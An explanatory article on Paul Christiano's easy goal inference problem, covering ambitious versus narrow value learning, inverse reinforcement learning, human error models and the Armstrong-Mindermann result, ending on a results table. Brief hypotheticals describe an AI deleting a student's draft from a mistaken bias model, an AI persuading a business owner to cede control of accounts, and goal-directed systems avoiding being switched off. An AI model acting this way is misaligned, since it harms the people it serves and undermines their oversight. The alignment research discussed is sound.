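# Paul Christiano's easy goal inference problem and the doubts about ambitious value learning

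## What ambitious and narrow value learning mean

Value learning is an approach to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to. Developers have an AI learn what people want from data about their actions, statements and answers to questions, instead of writing its goals down by hand. Narrow value learning aims to learn what people want in limited tasks, such as how a user would like an appointment booked. Ambitious value learning aims to capture everything people care about, well enough that an AI acting on it could make better decisions than people make for themselves. In 2015 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that the ambitious version would remain difficult even with unlimited data and computing power, because a complete record of what a person would do does not show which of those actions are mistakes.

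Christiano made the argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), a post on his AI control blog. He later said that the post was six months older than a companion essay, *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* (4 October 2015), which dates it to about April 2015. Rohin Shah, a researcher at UC Berkeley, reposted the first essay in November 2018 and the second in January 2019 as part of *Value Learning*, a sequence of posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research.

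### Inferring goals from choices

Suppose an AI system watches a commuter drive to work every morning. She can take the motorway, which takes 30 minutes, or the river road, which takes 40 but is prettier. Her *policy* is the complete rule for what she does after any possible sequence of observations, including sequences that never occur. For example, it has her take the motorway on an ordinary day and the river road when the radio reports an accident. A *utility function* scores outcomes by how good they are. Here it might subtract points for each minute on the road and add a few for scenery. Machine learning papers usually call it a reward function.

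The system can record her policy, or at least a sample of it, but it cannot observe her utility function. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the attempt to infer the utility function from the policy by searching for the reward function that best explains her behaviour. Learning her goal is useful because a goal carries over to new situations better than a list of turns does. If she moves house, a system that has only copied her old turns has no example to follow, but one that has learned she wants to arrive quickly can plan a new route.

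Working back requires an assumption about how wanting leads to choosing. Suppose she always picks the better option. Then a single trip along the river road would prove the river road at least as good that day, and the system would have no room for an absent-minded turn. Researchers therefore loosen the assumption. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) describes the usual substitute as noisy rationality, meaning that a person takes higher-value actions with higher probability. The Boltzmann-rational model makes this exact:

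P(a) ∝ exp(β U(a))

Here P(a) is the probability of choosing option a, U(a) is its utility, and ∝ means "proportional to". The actual probability of each option is its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the options. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If we ignore scenery and score each route by its minutes, the motorway gets −30 and the river road −40. With β at 0, the commuter is equally likely to take either route. At 0.1, the odds in favour of the motorway are e to the power 1, about 2.7 to 1, so she takes it on 73 per cent of mornings. At 0.5, the odds are 148 to 1. As β grows without limit, her chance of taking the slower route approaches zero.

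IRL runs the same calculation backwards. If the system sees 73 motorway mornings in 100, it takes the logarithm of the odds, gets roughly 1, and reads that as β times the gap in utility between the routes. It can't separate the two factors, because the record would be the same whether she acted carefully on a small gap or carelessly on a large one. Researchers therefore have to fix β by assumption or absorb it into the units of utility. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, write the formula without β and replace U with Q, the immediate reward from an action plus the best reward the person can expect afterwards, with later rewards discounted. That matters for driving, since turning onto a slip road brings no reward in itself and is a good move only because of where it leads.

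The formula also describes how the commuter makes mistakes. If only minutes count, her 27 river-road mornings are random slips, which are less likely the more minutes they would add to her trip. An *error model* is an account of how a person's actions depart from what would best serve their goals; Shah calls it a "mistake model". The error models in use when Christiano wrote were very simple, ranging from random noise in the observations of an expert's behaviour to Boltzmann-type assumptions, in which choices are random but better actions are more likely.

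People also make systematic errors, though. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. A human observer recognises the planning fallacy, which is the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. A system that assumes human errors are only random can't tell whether the student underestimated the time and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A system that assumes the wrong bias may do worse. If it attributes the behaviour to a strong preference for near rewards over distant ones, it may conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy starting again.

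### The ambitious version

Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) presents ambitious value learning as a proposed answer to the *specification problem*, the problem of defining the behaviour we would want from an AI system. The definition only has to determine in theory what the AI should do, even if applying it would take infinite computing power or endless questions to a human. Shah assumes an AI that maximises expected utility, meaning that it picks the actions with the highest average utility, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The utility function must be an explicit part of the system, and it may depend on the whole history of events. The proposal is to learn that function from human behaviour and then maximise it.

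Ambitious value learning has the system learn the utility function because people who write goals down by hand tend to get them slightly wrong, and slight errors can be enough for bad results. Machine learning, by contrast, is good at picking out one hypothesis from an enormous number. The function has to be far richer than the one for the two routes, which covered only minutes and scenery. The system must also judge whether the commuter would be better off in a different job, or how much a faster trip is worth against the safety of a stranger at a crossing. Imitating her isn't enough either, because imitation, the aim of much work on IRL, at best matches human performance, and ambitious value learning aims to exceed it.

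Shah lets the designers place a person in a simulated world of any complexity, with false memories of the life that led there, and watch what the person does. With such data and unlimited computation, several practical worries no longer apply: that the AI acts on its utility function before it has finished learning it, that the function breaks down in conditions unlike those it came from, and that the learning process settles on a poor answer. The remaining question is whether the idea works in the best case. Christiano had earlier called this best case the "easy goal inference problem". By "goal inference" he meant value learning, as he confirmed in the forum discussion, and he took for granted the aim of doing much better than humans.

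Wei Dai, commenting on Shah's post, objected that false memories of a different life would create a different person with different values, so the observations may never fit one consistent utility function. Shah suggested keeping the person's real memories and adding invented ones only from the present day onward. But Shah also granted that anyone who thinks different experiences lead to different values has a very good reason to consider the framework doomed, along with every other scheme in which an AI optimises some expected utility.

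People contradict themselves so often that it is also unclear whether a "true" utility function exists. In the same discussion, Shah suggested imagining a ranking of every possible sequence of actions, taking the best one, and finding a utility function for which it is optimal. Such a function exists as long as the ranking does, but all the difficulty is then in producing the ranking. Another commenter objected that someone has to decide what counts as best, and could always worry about deciding wrongly. Shah agreed that the idea is normative and that it assumes a "best" mistake model.

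### Two definitions of the narrow version

Christiano was the first to draw the distinction, and *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* presents it as two ends of a spectrum. At the ambitious end, the AI learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes. It could keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow, and if humanity disappeared it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would have wanted. Over months and years, its subgoals might be very different from those its user would have chosen. At the narrow end, the AI learns the subgoals the user is actually pursuing and the user's instrumental values, meaning what the user wants for the sake of something else. For example, it learns that the user is trying to schedule an appointment for Tuesday and wants to avoid inconveniencing anyone. It may correct errors that the user would recognise as errors, but it will not replace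 the appointment with something it judges to be a better use of the user's life.

Shah defines narrow value learning as producing the behaviour people want in some limited domain, without expecting it to carry over to novel circumstances. Shah defined it by behaviour to include systems that don't explicitly represent anyone's preferences. The simplest example is an AI that imitates its supervisor. Learning from a supervisor's judgments also counts, and can produce an AI that outperforms the supervisor, because people can often recognise a good performance that they could not give themselves.

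The appointment example also shows how the two definitions can classify the same system differently. Suppose a firm trains a scheduling assistant on thousands of emails from a skilled secretary until it writes more or less what the secretary would have written. It books Tuesday appointments well, so it is a case of narrow value learning by Shah's definition. It may not be one by Christiano's, because the assistant may have learned only which replies tend to follow which messages, and not that anybody wants Tuesday. If the clinic's email stopped working, a system that had learned the subgoal could look for another way to reach it, such as the clinic's online booking form, while one that had only learned to imitate the secretary would have no example to follow.

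A commenter made much the same point to Shah, saying that imitators fit Shah's definition but not Christiano's. The commenter said the same of approval-directed agents, which take the action they expect their overseer would rate highest after thinking at length. Shah agreed that both fit the first definition but doubted that they fall outside the second, because an imitator good enough to work effectively in a domain would have to learn the relevant instrumental goals. Shah said the shared name was deliberate because the two definitions seemed to be different ways of describing the same thing. That is plausible for very good imitators, but less so for a mediocre one that books most appointments correctly without having learned any goal.

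The definitions also differ over breadth. Shah ranks narrow systems by how general they are. A system that learns what food someone likes is very specific; one that works out a person's life goals and helps achieve them is very general; and one that behaves well on every possible input amounts to ambitious value learning plus a practical way to carry it out. Christiano doesn't use breadth to separate narrow from ambitious learning. He counts staying in effective control of one's AI systems among the instrumental goals a narrow learner could pursue, even though that goal bears on almost every domain.

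### Why anyone wanted the whole utility function

In 2015, Christiano's impression was that practically oriented researchers mostly had the narrow version in mind, while those interested in AI safety for its own sake mostly thought about the ambitious one. Shah set out the second group's standard argument for this focus at the end of the sequence, in order to reject it.

The argument for ambitious value learning starts from the ways an agent can be exploited. If the commuter prefers the motorway to the river road, the river road to the train, and the train to the motorway, she will pay a little for each swap and end up where she began, with less money. Theorems in decision theory link freedom from such patterns, together with a few further conditions, to maximising expected utility. People should not be able to exploit an agent much more intelligent than any human, since it could find and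 repair any weakness they could find. So it must look to them like a maximiser of expected utility, and its makers could have influenced only which utility function it maximises. They have to choose that function well, because what people value is complicated, and under hard optimisation even a slightly wrong function can lead to catastrophe. (This is an application of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when someone makes it a target.) Anyone who accepts this argument will think that learning a few subgoals doesn't address the problem.

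Shah rejects the step from "cannot be exploited" to "only the utility function is left", because *any* behaviour maximises some utility function. For any policy, we can define a utility function that gives a history of events the score 1 if every action in it is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. An agent following that policy always gets the top score, even if it is the commuter who pays to go round in circles. So saying that a superintelligent AI will maximise expected utility doesn't rule out any behaviour. Shah gives the example of a pocket calculator, which can be described as an agent that aims to give correct answers. This description works until somebody hits the calculator with a hammer. It still predicts that 5 + 3 will give 8, but anyone who knows how calculators work expects no answer.

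The reply depends on letting utility functions range over whole histories. If utility may depend only on money and travel time, then paying to go in circles is incoherent, and the standard argument becomes somewhat more convincing. But that restriction doesn't follow from the mathematics and has to be added as a claim about what the agent cares about. Shah was close to certain that the coherence argument alone gives no useful information about the systems people will build, though the post also included a warning to treat its strong claims as impressions that many researchers would probably disagree with.

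Shah still took the danger seriously. All the classic worries apply to an AI whose internal reasoning consists of maximising the expectation of a simple utility function. Shah also thought it likely that people will build systems that try to pursue goals, and such systems can acquire subgoals that help with almost any goal, like gathering resources and avoiding being switched off. But if AI systems become goal-directed because people make them so, and not because mathematics forces every superintelligent AI to be goal-directed, then people have options for safety besides getting the goal right. They can try to build a system that follows human norms while it carries out a task, or a set of narrow learners that each help within one domain and leave the long-term goals to their users.

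## Why a full record of behaviour does not show what a person wants

Christiano called inferring people's goals from their behaviour "a particularly promising angle on the AI safety problem", because researchers can build such systems now and see whether their ability to control AI is keeping pace with their ability to build it. But he thought this approach relied on the optimistic assumption that researchers can model a person as an imperfect rational agent and then extract the values the person is imperfectly pursuing. He set the practical difficulties aside to examine that assumption by itself.

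### What the easy problem grants

In the easy goal inference problem, the AI has unlimited computation and a person's complete policy, written out as a lookup table. It has to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants".

With unlimited computation, the AI can try every hypothesis that a computer could express and check each one against all the data, so it won't fail just because the right answer takes too long to find.

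The lookup table removes the worry about having too little data. Watching the commuter for a year would show a few hundred mornings, while the table also covers mornings that never happen and what she would say if anyone asked about her route. Nobody could build such a table, because even if she could see only one of two things each second, five minutes would allow 2^300 different sequences, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

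Any reasonable representation of her preferences also counts as an answer, even if it isn't a utility function and some of its details are wrong. Christiano suggested making the problem even easier by considering a person in a toy universe who makes relatively simple decisions, but he thought even this version was very tough.

However, the AI gets no access to the person's brain and no definition of "wants". The table lists observations and actions but does not mark any action as a mistake. Christiano chose the concessions he did make because he expected ordinary progress in AI to deliver something like them anyway, namely systems that predict people fairly well and match expert performance. He wanted to know what would still be missing once such systems existed.

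### The argument in five premises

His argument that something important would be missing runs as follows:

1. In the long run, many important uses of AI require better decisions than the available human experts can make.
2. A perfectly accurate model of a person gives imitation of that person and nothing more.
3. Any improvement on the person must therefore come from an error model, which determines what the AI should do differently.
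4. People are not rational agents with some noise added, and there may be no good answer to what a "perfect" version of a person would do.
5. Predictive accuracy, the usual test of a learned model, cannot separate the good part of a human decision from the bad part.

If all five hold, an AI with the whole table and unlimited computing power still can't work out what the person wants, unless somebody gives it an error model that didn't come from the table.

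### Why copying the person is not enough

Designers do not have to aim for an AI that outperforms human experts. If they only want a car that drives as well as a good driver, Christiano agrees that IRL is "clearly a powerful approach". Aiming higher is a problem only when nobody can write down a score. A chess program can outplay its programmers without a model of their mistakes because they can define what counts as winning. Nobody can define a well-designed city this way, so the AI has to learn the standard from people whose own designs are flawed.

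An accurate model of a person gives only imitation, almost by definition. If the commuter misses her exit whenever it rains, a perfect model of her misses it too. Christiano defended this claim in April 2015, in the comments under Kaj Sotala's post *Concept Safety* (2015), against Jacob Cannell, who thought the easy problem might take only about 100 lines of mathematics. Christiano granted that Cannell's method would produce a model that predicted people well, but asked, "Now you have a simulation of a human; what do you do with it?"

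Cannell answered by describing an experiment in which a program learns to play Atari games with the score hidden, and has to infer a reward function from recordings of expert players. A program trained only to copy the experts would learn their errors and level off at human skill. A program using IRL should infer something close to the real score, and could then play better than the experts.

Christiano agreed that the IRL program would probably beat the copier. But he thought that even with unlimited data, existing methods would reach perfect play only in extremely simple environments. Most of them, and perhaps all, would settle on what he called the modal human policy, which takes the expert's most likely action in each state. This is a little better than pure imitation because it removes occasional mistakes. If an expert makes the right jump nine times in ten, the modal policy makes it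 every time. But it repeats any mistake the expert usually makes, so if the expert jumps too early six times in ten, the modal policy always jumps too early.

Even that small gain depends on an error model, which assumes that rare actions are mistakes. Cannell's broader suggestion, to learn a person's reward function and then pair it with better knowledge of the world, more speed and fewer limits on planning, also needs an error model. Before the AI can replace the person's faulty knowledge and planning, it has to know which parts of the behaviour came from those faults and which came from the person's goals. Adding only speed doesn't require identifying any mistakes. A copy of an expert that runs a thousand times faster gets far more done. Its individual decisions are no better than the expert's, but it has time to check its work and consider alternatives. The third premise is therefore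 too strong if it covers every way of outperforming a person.

There is experimental evidence that modelling how people reason helps in inferring their rewards. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* examines construals, the simplified pictures of a task that people use when they plan. In a gridworld, a small artificial environment made of squares, IRL agents that modelled both the person's construal and the reward did better than agents that modelled only the reward. Human participants also took construals into account, and their guesses about rewards were much closer to those of the agent that modelled both than to those of the reward-only agent. Christiano expected a simple error model to work in simple domains like a gridworld, so the result doesn't show that anyone could write one for a person's whole life.

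### A wrong answer about pi

A commenter on the 2018 repost gave an example of how much inferences about a person's values depend on the error model. A person who could shoot their own foot off chooses not to, and an AI watching this concludes that the person values having feet. Next, someone asks the person whether the Nth digit of pi is even, for a very large N, and will shoot the foot off if the answer is wrong. The person answers wrongly.

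Suppose the AI assumes that people are perfectly rational. A perfectly rational agent never runs out of time to calculate, so it would have known the digit. The AI has to conclude that the person gave the wrong answer on purpose. To reconcile this with the earlier choice, it infers that people generally like to keep their feet but enjoy losing one when asked a maths question. This utility function is odd, but it fits both observations perfectly.

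An AI that assumes limited computation instead infers that the person had to guess, because nobody could work out the digit in time. Someone who wanted to keep the foot would guess wrongly half the time, and so would someone who wanted to lose it. The wrong answer is therefore no evidence of which the person wanted, and the AI keeps the belief it formed from the plain choice. The Boltzmann-rational model would not have given this result, because it treats a mistake as less likely the worse its consequences, whereas the chance of guessing the digit correctly is one half whether the person stands to lose a foot or a penny.

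The commenter concluded that easy decisions are better evidence of a person's goals than hard ones, and proposed building this into the AI. The AI could model people as something like AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that chooses as well as it can within fixed limits on computing time and program length. It would start with prior probabilities for the limits a person might have and the goals they might pursue, favouring simple goals and methods of choosing that are fast and roughly correct. It would then update these probabilities based on what the person did. The commenter admitted that AIXI-tl probably makes different kinds of mistakes from people.

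Christiano replied that "a lot of magic" was happening in the prior and that removing the magic was the open problem. He was pessimistic about solving it and preferred to define what people value through a process of deliberation.

The objection is strong because the pi example works only if a lack of computing power caused the mistake. Suppose a man means to be asleep by eleven and is still watching television at midnight. Switching off a television takes almost no calculation, so an AI that attributes all mistakes to limited computation will treat this as an easy decision and therefore as good evidence that he prefers television to sleep. To see it as a mistake, the AI needs a prior that includes weakness of will and some idea of when it operates. But the designers can't just add every possible weakness to the prior. If it gives enough weight to people who get easy decisions wrong, even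 a person's choice not to shoot off their own foot is only weak evidence that they want to keep it.

### Whether there is a perfect version of a person

The pi example assumes that the person has a clear goal and fails to reach it. Christiano doubted that people are generally like this. He described human decisions as the product of a messy collection of interacting processes, which evolution shaped for reproduction. A principled answer to what the brain is optimising would most likely be something like reproductive success, which isn't what people mean by their values. He could imagine progress in cognitive science producing a better answer, but thought it much more likely that scientists would find the question badly defined.

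Cannell disagreed, saying that the most successful general theory of the brain treats it as a reinforcement learning agent, which learns to act so as to collect reward. Christiano, replying under Sotala's post, accepted that such a model could describe human behaviour well but doubted whether its utility function would match what people care about. He said he would be very surprised if some separate part of the brain held a "human utility function". Neuroscientists disagree on a related point. Much research on economic choice assumes that the brain assigns a value to each option and then compares them, while some researchers argue that the same evidence fits a brain that learns directly what to do.

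The fourth premise combines a well-supported claim, that human errors are not just noise, with a speculative one, that no perfect version of a person exists. The planning fallacy is enough to show the first. The second is harder to establish, and the easy problem requires only a reasonable approximation of what a person wants. The commuter who drives to her old office on the first day of a new job has made a mistake by anyone's standard, including her own. An account of human error that covered only cases like hers would still help an AI, but it would be little use for designing a city, where the people affected may never agree on what the mistakes were.

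### Why better predictions do not help

In most of machine learning, developers compare models by how well they predict. Cannell expected the same method to work for learning what a person wants. With unlimited data, the AI would find the best possible explanation of human behaviour, which would include the utility function.

Christiano replied that the designers can include a box labelled "utility function" in the model, but nothing in the fitting process makes the AI put a person's values there. The simplest accurate account of a person would probably describe the many mental processes behind each decision directly. If the designers require the box, the AI can still fill it with a function that looks up what the person would do and rewards exactly that. The model would then predict the person perfectly, but a more capable agent maximising the function would only imitate the person.

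To examine the objection, Cannell wrote out a standard model of an agent that picks the action with the highest value of Q. In slightly tidied notation:

Q(s, a) = Σ p(s, a, s′) [R(s′) + g V(s′)]

Q means the same as before. The sum runs over every situation s′ that might follow action a in situation s, p is the probability the agent gives to each, R is the reward there, V is the value from there on, and g is the discount. Cannell then saw that probabilities and rewards are multiplied together, which is a problem because each can partly substitute for the other.

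One morning the commuter takes the river road, which takes 40 minutes, although the motorway takes 30 when there is no jam. Two different explanations predict this choice. She may think the scenery is worth the extra ten minutes, which would be a fact about R. Or she may care only about time but believe there is an even chance of a jam that would add half an hour to the motorway trip. She would then expect the motorway to take 45 minutes, which would be a fact about p.

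The full table can separate these two, because it contains what she would do if she learned that the motorway was clear. If she would switch to it, the belief was probably responsible. If not, she may love the scenery, distrust the traffic report, or be driving out of habit. The AI can look up how she would explain her choice, but then it has to decide how far to trust people's explanations of their own behaviour. More entries rule out more accounts, but some accounts with different goals will always fit every entry. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann later proved that if a person might have any values and any biases, no amount of behaviour singles out one pairing of the two.

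Cannell's revised proposal limited the world model to roughly the complexity of the human cortex and trained it first on data in which nobody acts, so that it would learn how the world works before learning about goals. Cannell acknowledged that this didn't fully answer the objection, and that later versions would probably need increasingly complex models of human-like brains. Cannell thereby conceded much of the fifth premise, because the extra structure would come from assumptions about brains, not from a better fit to behaviour.

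Christiano thought a program could probably reach optimal play in Atari games if its designers strongly favoured simple reward functions and gave little weight to the recordings of experts. The real score is a simple function, and a program that settled on it could treat the experts' odd moves as errors. But the program would then be using a model that predicts the experts less accurately than another model would. This works for Atari because the designers already know that the goal is simple.

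### How strong the claim is

Christiano wrote that the problem "remains wide open", and that an error model was unlikely to be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. His reason appears in Sotala's thread. An error model has to predict, among other things, which considerations a person won't have time to think about, so it has to describe how the person thinks. He suspected it would end up exactly as complex as the brain. Choosing the simplest model is then no longer a good way to find values. For example, if the error model is a million lines long and the utility function a hundred, a change that ruins the utility function but saves two hundred lines elsewhere makes the whole model shorter.

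This is an informed guess about difficulty, and Christiano offered no proof. He did not claim that writing an error model is impossible or as hard as alignment as a whole. He expected AI systems to become good at predicting people, and a good predictor is also a very large model that nobody writes by hand, so size is not the main obstacle. Developers can train a predictor because they can check its predictions against what people do, but they have no similar check for an error model.

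Christiano also accepted that goal inference works in narrow domains, where people behave more or less rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. His example was driving from one place to another. He thought the approach probably could not work for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies. He left open the possibility that IRL in simple domains could be a building block for a full solution, perhaps even a fairly uncomplicated one. He asked only that researchers who study IRL for safety pay particular attention to modelling mistakes, and that more people work on the theory. He told Cannell that even a 75 per cent chance of the problem being solved wouldn't change his outlook much. The version of *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* posted under Christiano's name on 3 November 2018 has the same wording as Arbital's earlier copy, so he had not softened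 the claim by then.

### Objections from the forum

Commenters on the 2018 repost raised three objections. One was that Christiano had made the problem sound easier than it is, because some desires never affect behaviour. For example, an agent with two desires could be locked inside a second, unfeeling agent that lets only the first desire affect what it does. Even a complete policy would then contain no trace of the second desire. The commenter thought people might be partly like this, since they stop themselves from acting on certain desires or even talking about them, and suggested looking at the structure of the brain instead.

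Another commenter asked how a brain scan could show that such a desire was a real goal and not a pretence. A participant in the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?* had already made the similar point that anyone who looks inside the brain still needs to know how to interpret what is there, and Shah agreed. The locked-in agent is also an extreme case. The lookup table includes what a person would say in complete privacy, or to a stranger they will never meet again, so it would reveal many hidden desires. But if some desires never affect behaviour, the table is incomplete as evidence even before anyone looks for mistakes.

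A second objection was that an AI could work out what people want without a list of human mistakes. It could give people more and more time to think and information about the results of their actions, then extrapolate to what they would want with unlimited amounts of both. The commenter who suggested this wasn't sure it would count as a solution to the easy problem, but thought it might well solve the full one.

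In a comment on Shah's earlier post, a reader proposed a related scheme in which the AI first learns how a person wants their life to go, and then learns the person's values only from lives of that kind. Shah answered that this *is* an error model, because it assumes that people may be mistaken in anything they do except when they talk about how they want their life to go. Shah thought it better than most such models, but the reader expected to be wrong about that too. Shah accepted this, but said the result might still be close enough to the truth for a very good future.

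Extrapolation relies on the same kind of assumption, that people's judgments become more trustworthy as they learn and reflect. This assumption is far simpler than a catalogue of biases and may be roughly true, so the objection weakens the claim that an error model has to be as complex as a person, but an error model is still needed. Shah agreed that a person's life goals could depend on which convincing moral arguments they heard, so somebody would have to decide what people hear and in what order.

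A third way around the problem is to model only the human errors that matter for avoiding catastrophe. An AI needs to know enough not to kill people or take away their power to decide, but it may not need to know whether they would prefer a new city to be more like New York or more like Jakarta. The commenter who proposed this thought that a fairly short description of some human cognitive limitations might remove most of the risk. Another commenter suggested that when a preference is unclear, the AI should protect the person's ability to choose, even if this means satisfying some of their preferences less well.

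This gives up part of the first premise, because such an AI would not aim to make better decisions than people do about cities or careers. That may be a good trade for anyone mainly worried about disaster. But an AI meant to leave people in control still has to tell mistakes from real choices. Suppose an AI persuades a business owner to hand over control of the company's accounts. The owner may be delegating sensibly or may have fallen for a good sales pitch, and the record shows the same signature in both cases. To tell these cases apart, the AI needs a model of how people can be misled. That model could be much smaller than a full account of human error, but it would have to be right about the cases where the stakes are highest.

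## Whether assumptions about human error can fill the gap

Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between a cigarette and a piece of gum, and takes the cigarette 90 per cent of the time. The odds are 9 to 1, so under the Boltzmann-rational model β times the difference in value is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. If β is 1, the cigarette is worth 2.2 points more than the gum. If β is 0.1, it is worth 22 points more. If β is −1, meaning the person tends to pick the option that is worse for them, the gum is worth 2.2 points more. All three combinations of β and difference in value fit the person's choices equally well.

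The choice between a β of 1 and 0.1 is often harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a wrong but positive β leaves the ranking of policies intact, because it only stretches or shrinks the scale of the inferred rewards. The value of β matters when the AI compares choices that the person made with different degrees of care. Suppose calm decisions, with β at 1, show that avoiding a sore throat the next day is worth 10 points to the smoker. If the AI assumes that β is also 1 during a craving, it will infer that the throat matters more than the cigarette, but if it assumes that β drops to 0.1, it will infer the opposite. The sign of β matters even more, since it determines whether a helpful AI should buy the cigarettes or hide them. A negative β is not absurd for a smoker who has been trying to quit for years.

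### Any goal fits any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) extended the problem from β to every possible kind of human error. They describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function and a *planner*. The planner is a function that turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes the person's biases. A pair is compatible with a policy if its planner turns its reward function into that policy. As in the easy goal inference problem, the AI already knows the person's entire policy.

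Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, since a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. A smoker's behavior is therefore compatible with loving cigarettes, hating them, or caring only about stamps.

Three compatible pairs are especially simple, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate:

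- The person wants nothing and follows the policy anyway.
- The person gets 1 point for each action that the policy prescribes and 0 for any other, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person loses 1 point for each action that the policy prescribes, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Researchers already knew that IRL leaves some ambiguity about an agent's rewards. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change the agent's choices. Researchers can remove other ambiguities by watching a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments. But if an agent makes errors of an unknown kind, watching it do more tasks may not help.

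The possible damage is large. *Regret* is the gap between the value an AI achieves and the value it could have achieved. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues. If the true reward function could be anything, then whatever the AI does, some reward function gives it at least half of the worst possible regret. Suppose the AI must press one of two buttons, each worth between −1 and 1. Pressing the wrong one could leave it 2 points worse off than pressing the other. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, and no other strategy guarantees less.

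### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists usually do, won't identify the true pair of planner and reward function. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Any compatible pair already contains the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function produces it. A few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, so the true pair can't be much simpler than they are.

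The true pair of planner and reward function also has a mirror image that produces the same behaviour. If we reverse the sign of every reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward function it is given, the two changes cancel. The mirror image is about as simple as the original, but an AI that maximised the reversed rewards would give the person the opposite of what they want.

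Armstrong and Mindermann proved the theorem and proved that the degenerate pairs fit the behavior. Their simplicity results hold only for a "reasonable" programming language, one in which the few extra lines really are few, and nobody has settled what counts as reasonable. They only conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. Their evidence is that human errors are intricate and that people disagree about them. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human error would have to include that difference.

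One critic replied that this evidence shows that the true pair is complex, but not that anything simpler produces the same behaviour. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program for it may represent what the person wants and how they pursue it. The degenerate pairs would then contain that program plus a few extra lines, so a search for the simplest pair would find the true one first. The critic added that the argument would also rule out physics. Physicists divide the history of the universe into initial conditions and laws, but they could also divide it into an empty starting state and a law that lists everything that happens.

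Armstrong answered that physicists are trying to predict events, and that they would succeed with unlimited data and computing power. Someone who could predict a person perfectly would still have to decide which parts of the person's behaviour were errors. Unlike the degenerate pairs, the true pair also contains information about how biased the person is in each situation, and nobody has found a simple way to compute this from the policy.

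The critic is right that the paper doesn't establish its conjecture. But even if the true pair is the simplest, its mirror image remains a problem, because the two differ by only a couple of minus signs. The critic also expected simplicity to be insufficient, because a mature science of the brain would probably describe many components, and people would still have to debate which ones an AI should serve and which it should improve on.

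In the discussion of his post *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah said that people infer one another's goals surprisingly well given the theorem, and suggested that they may be born with a prior that others are fairly good at getting what they want. A commenter objected that nobody could tell a business owner who maximises profit from one who is trying, and failing, to minimise it. Shah replied that he would not believe in the second owner. Another commenter suggested that people simulate others on their own, similar brains, and noted that they have more trouble with those whose brains work unusually.

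Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people must share such assumptions. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a rational choice, and observation alone can't establish them. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out value learning if researchers can supply the right assumptions.

### Writing the biases down or learning them

The most direct method is to tell the AI which bias to expect. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman showed how to infer what people value given an exact model of their errors, such as hyperbolic discounting. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but when the thirtieth day comes, some take the $100. Hyperbolic discounters weight immediate rewards so heavily that their preferences reverse in this way. With such a model, an AI could explain why a smoker resolves every evening to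 quit but smokes every morning.

A known bias can even make inference easier. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan give the example of two rewards of different sizes near a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which one they value more. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which lets an observer infer their preference.

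But the designers have to choose the right bias, and hyperbolic discounting is the model that led an AI to delete the graduate student's draft. Shah and colleagues therefore tested whether a program could learn the planner from data, using a neural network to model it. They simulated twelve demonstrators moving around 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or punishing squares. One demonstrator planned optimally, five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and six were noisy versions of these. The researchers gave the program 8,000 demonstrations and assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way on every grid.

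In one version, the researchers gave the program the rewards for 7,000 of the grids, and it learned the planner from those and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. In another, they gave it none of the rewards, and it first trained its planner to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted planner and rewards together. They scored each method by the true reward an agent would collect by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

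| Program's model of the demonstrator | Average of all twelve | Optimal demonstrator | Boltzmann-rational demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Learned from grids with known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Learned with the rewards, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Learned with the rewards, without that start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
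| Assumed near-optimal, with an exact planner in place of the network | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

Learning the demonstrator's biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. Shah and colleagues still called their findings mixed, because using a neural network lost more accuracy than learning the biases gained. With an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner scored 98.1, but that comparison favours it because its assumption about the demonstrator was almost correct. With a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the exact planner scored only 8.7.

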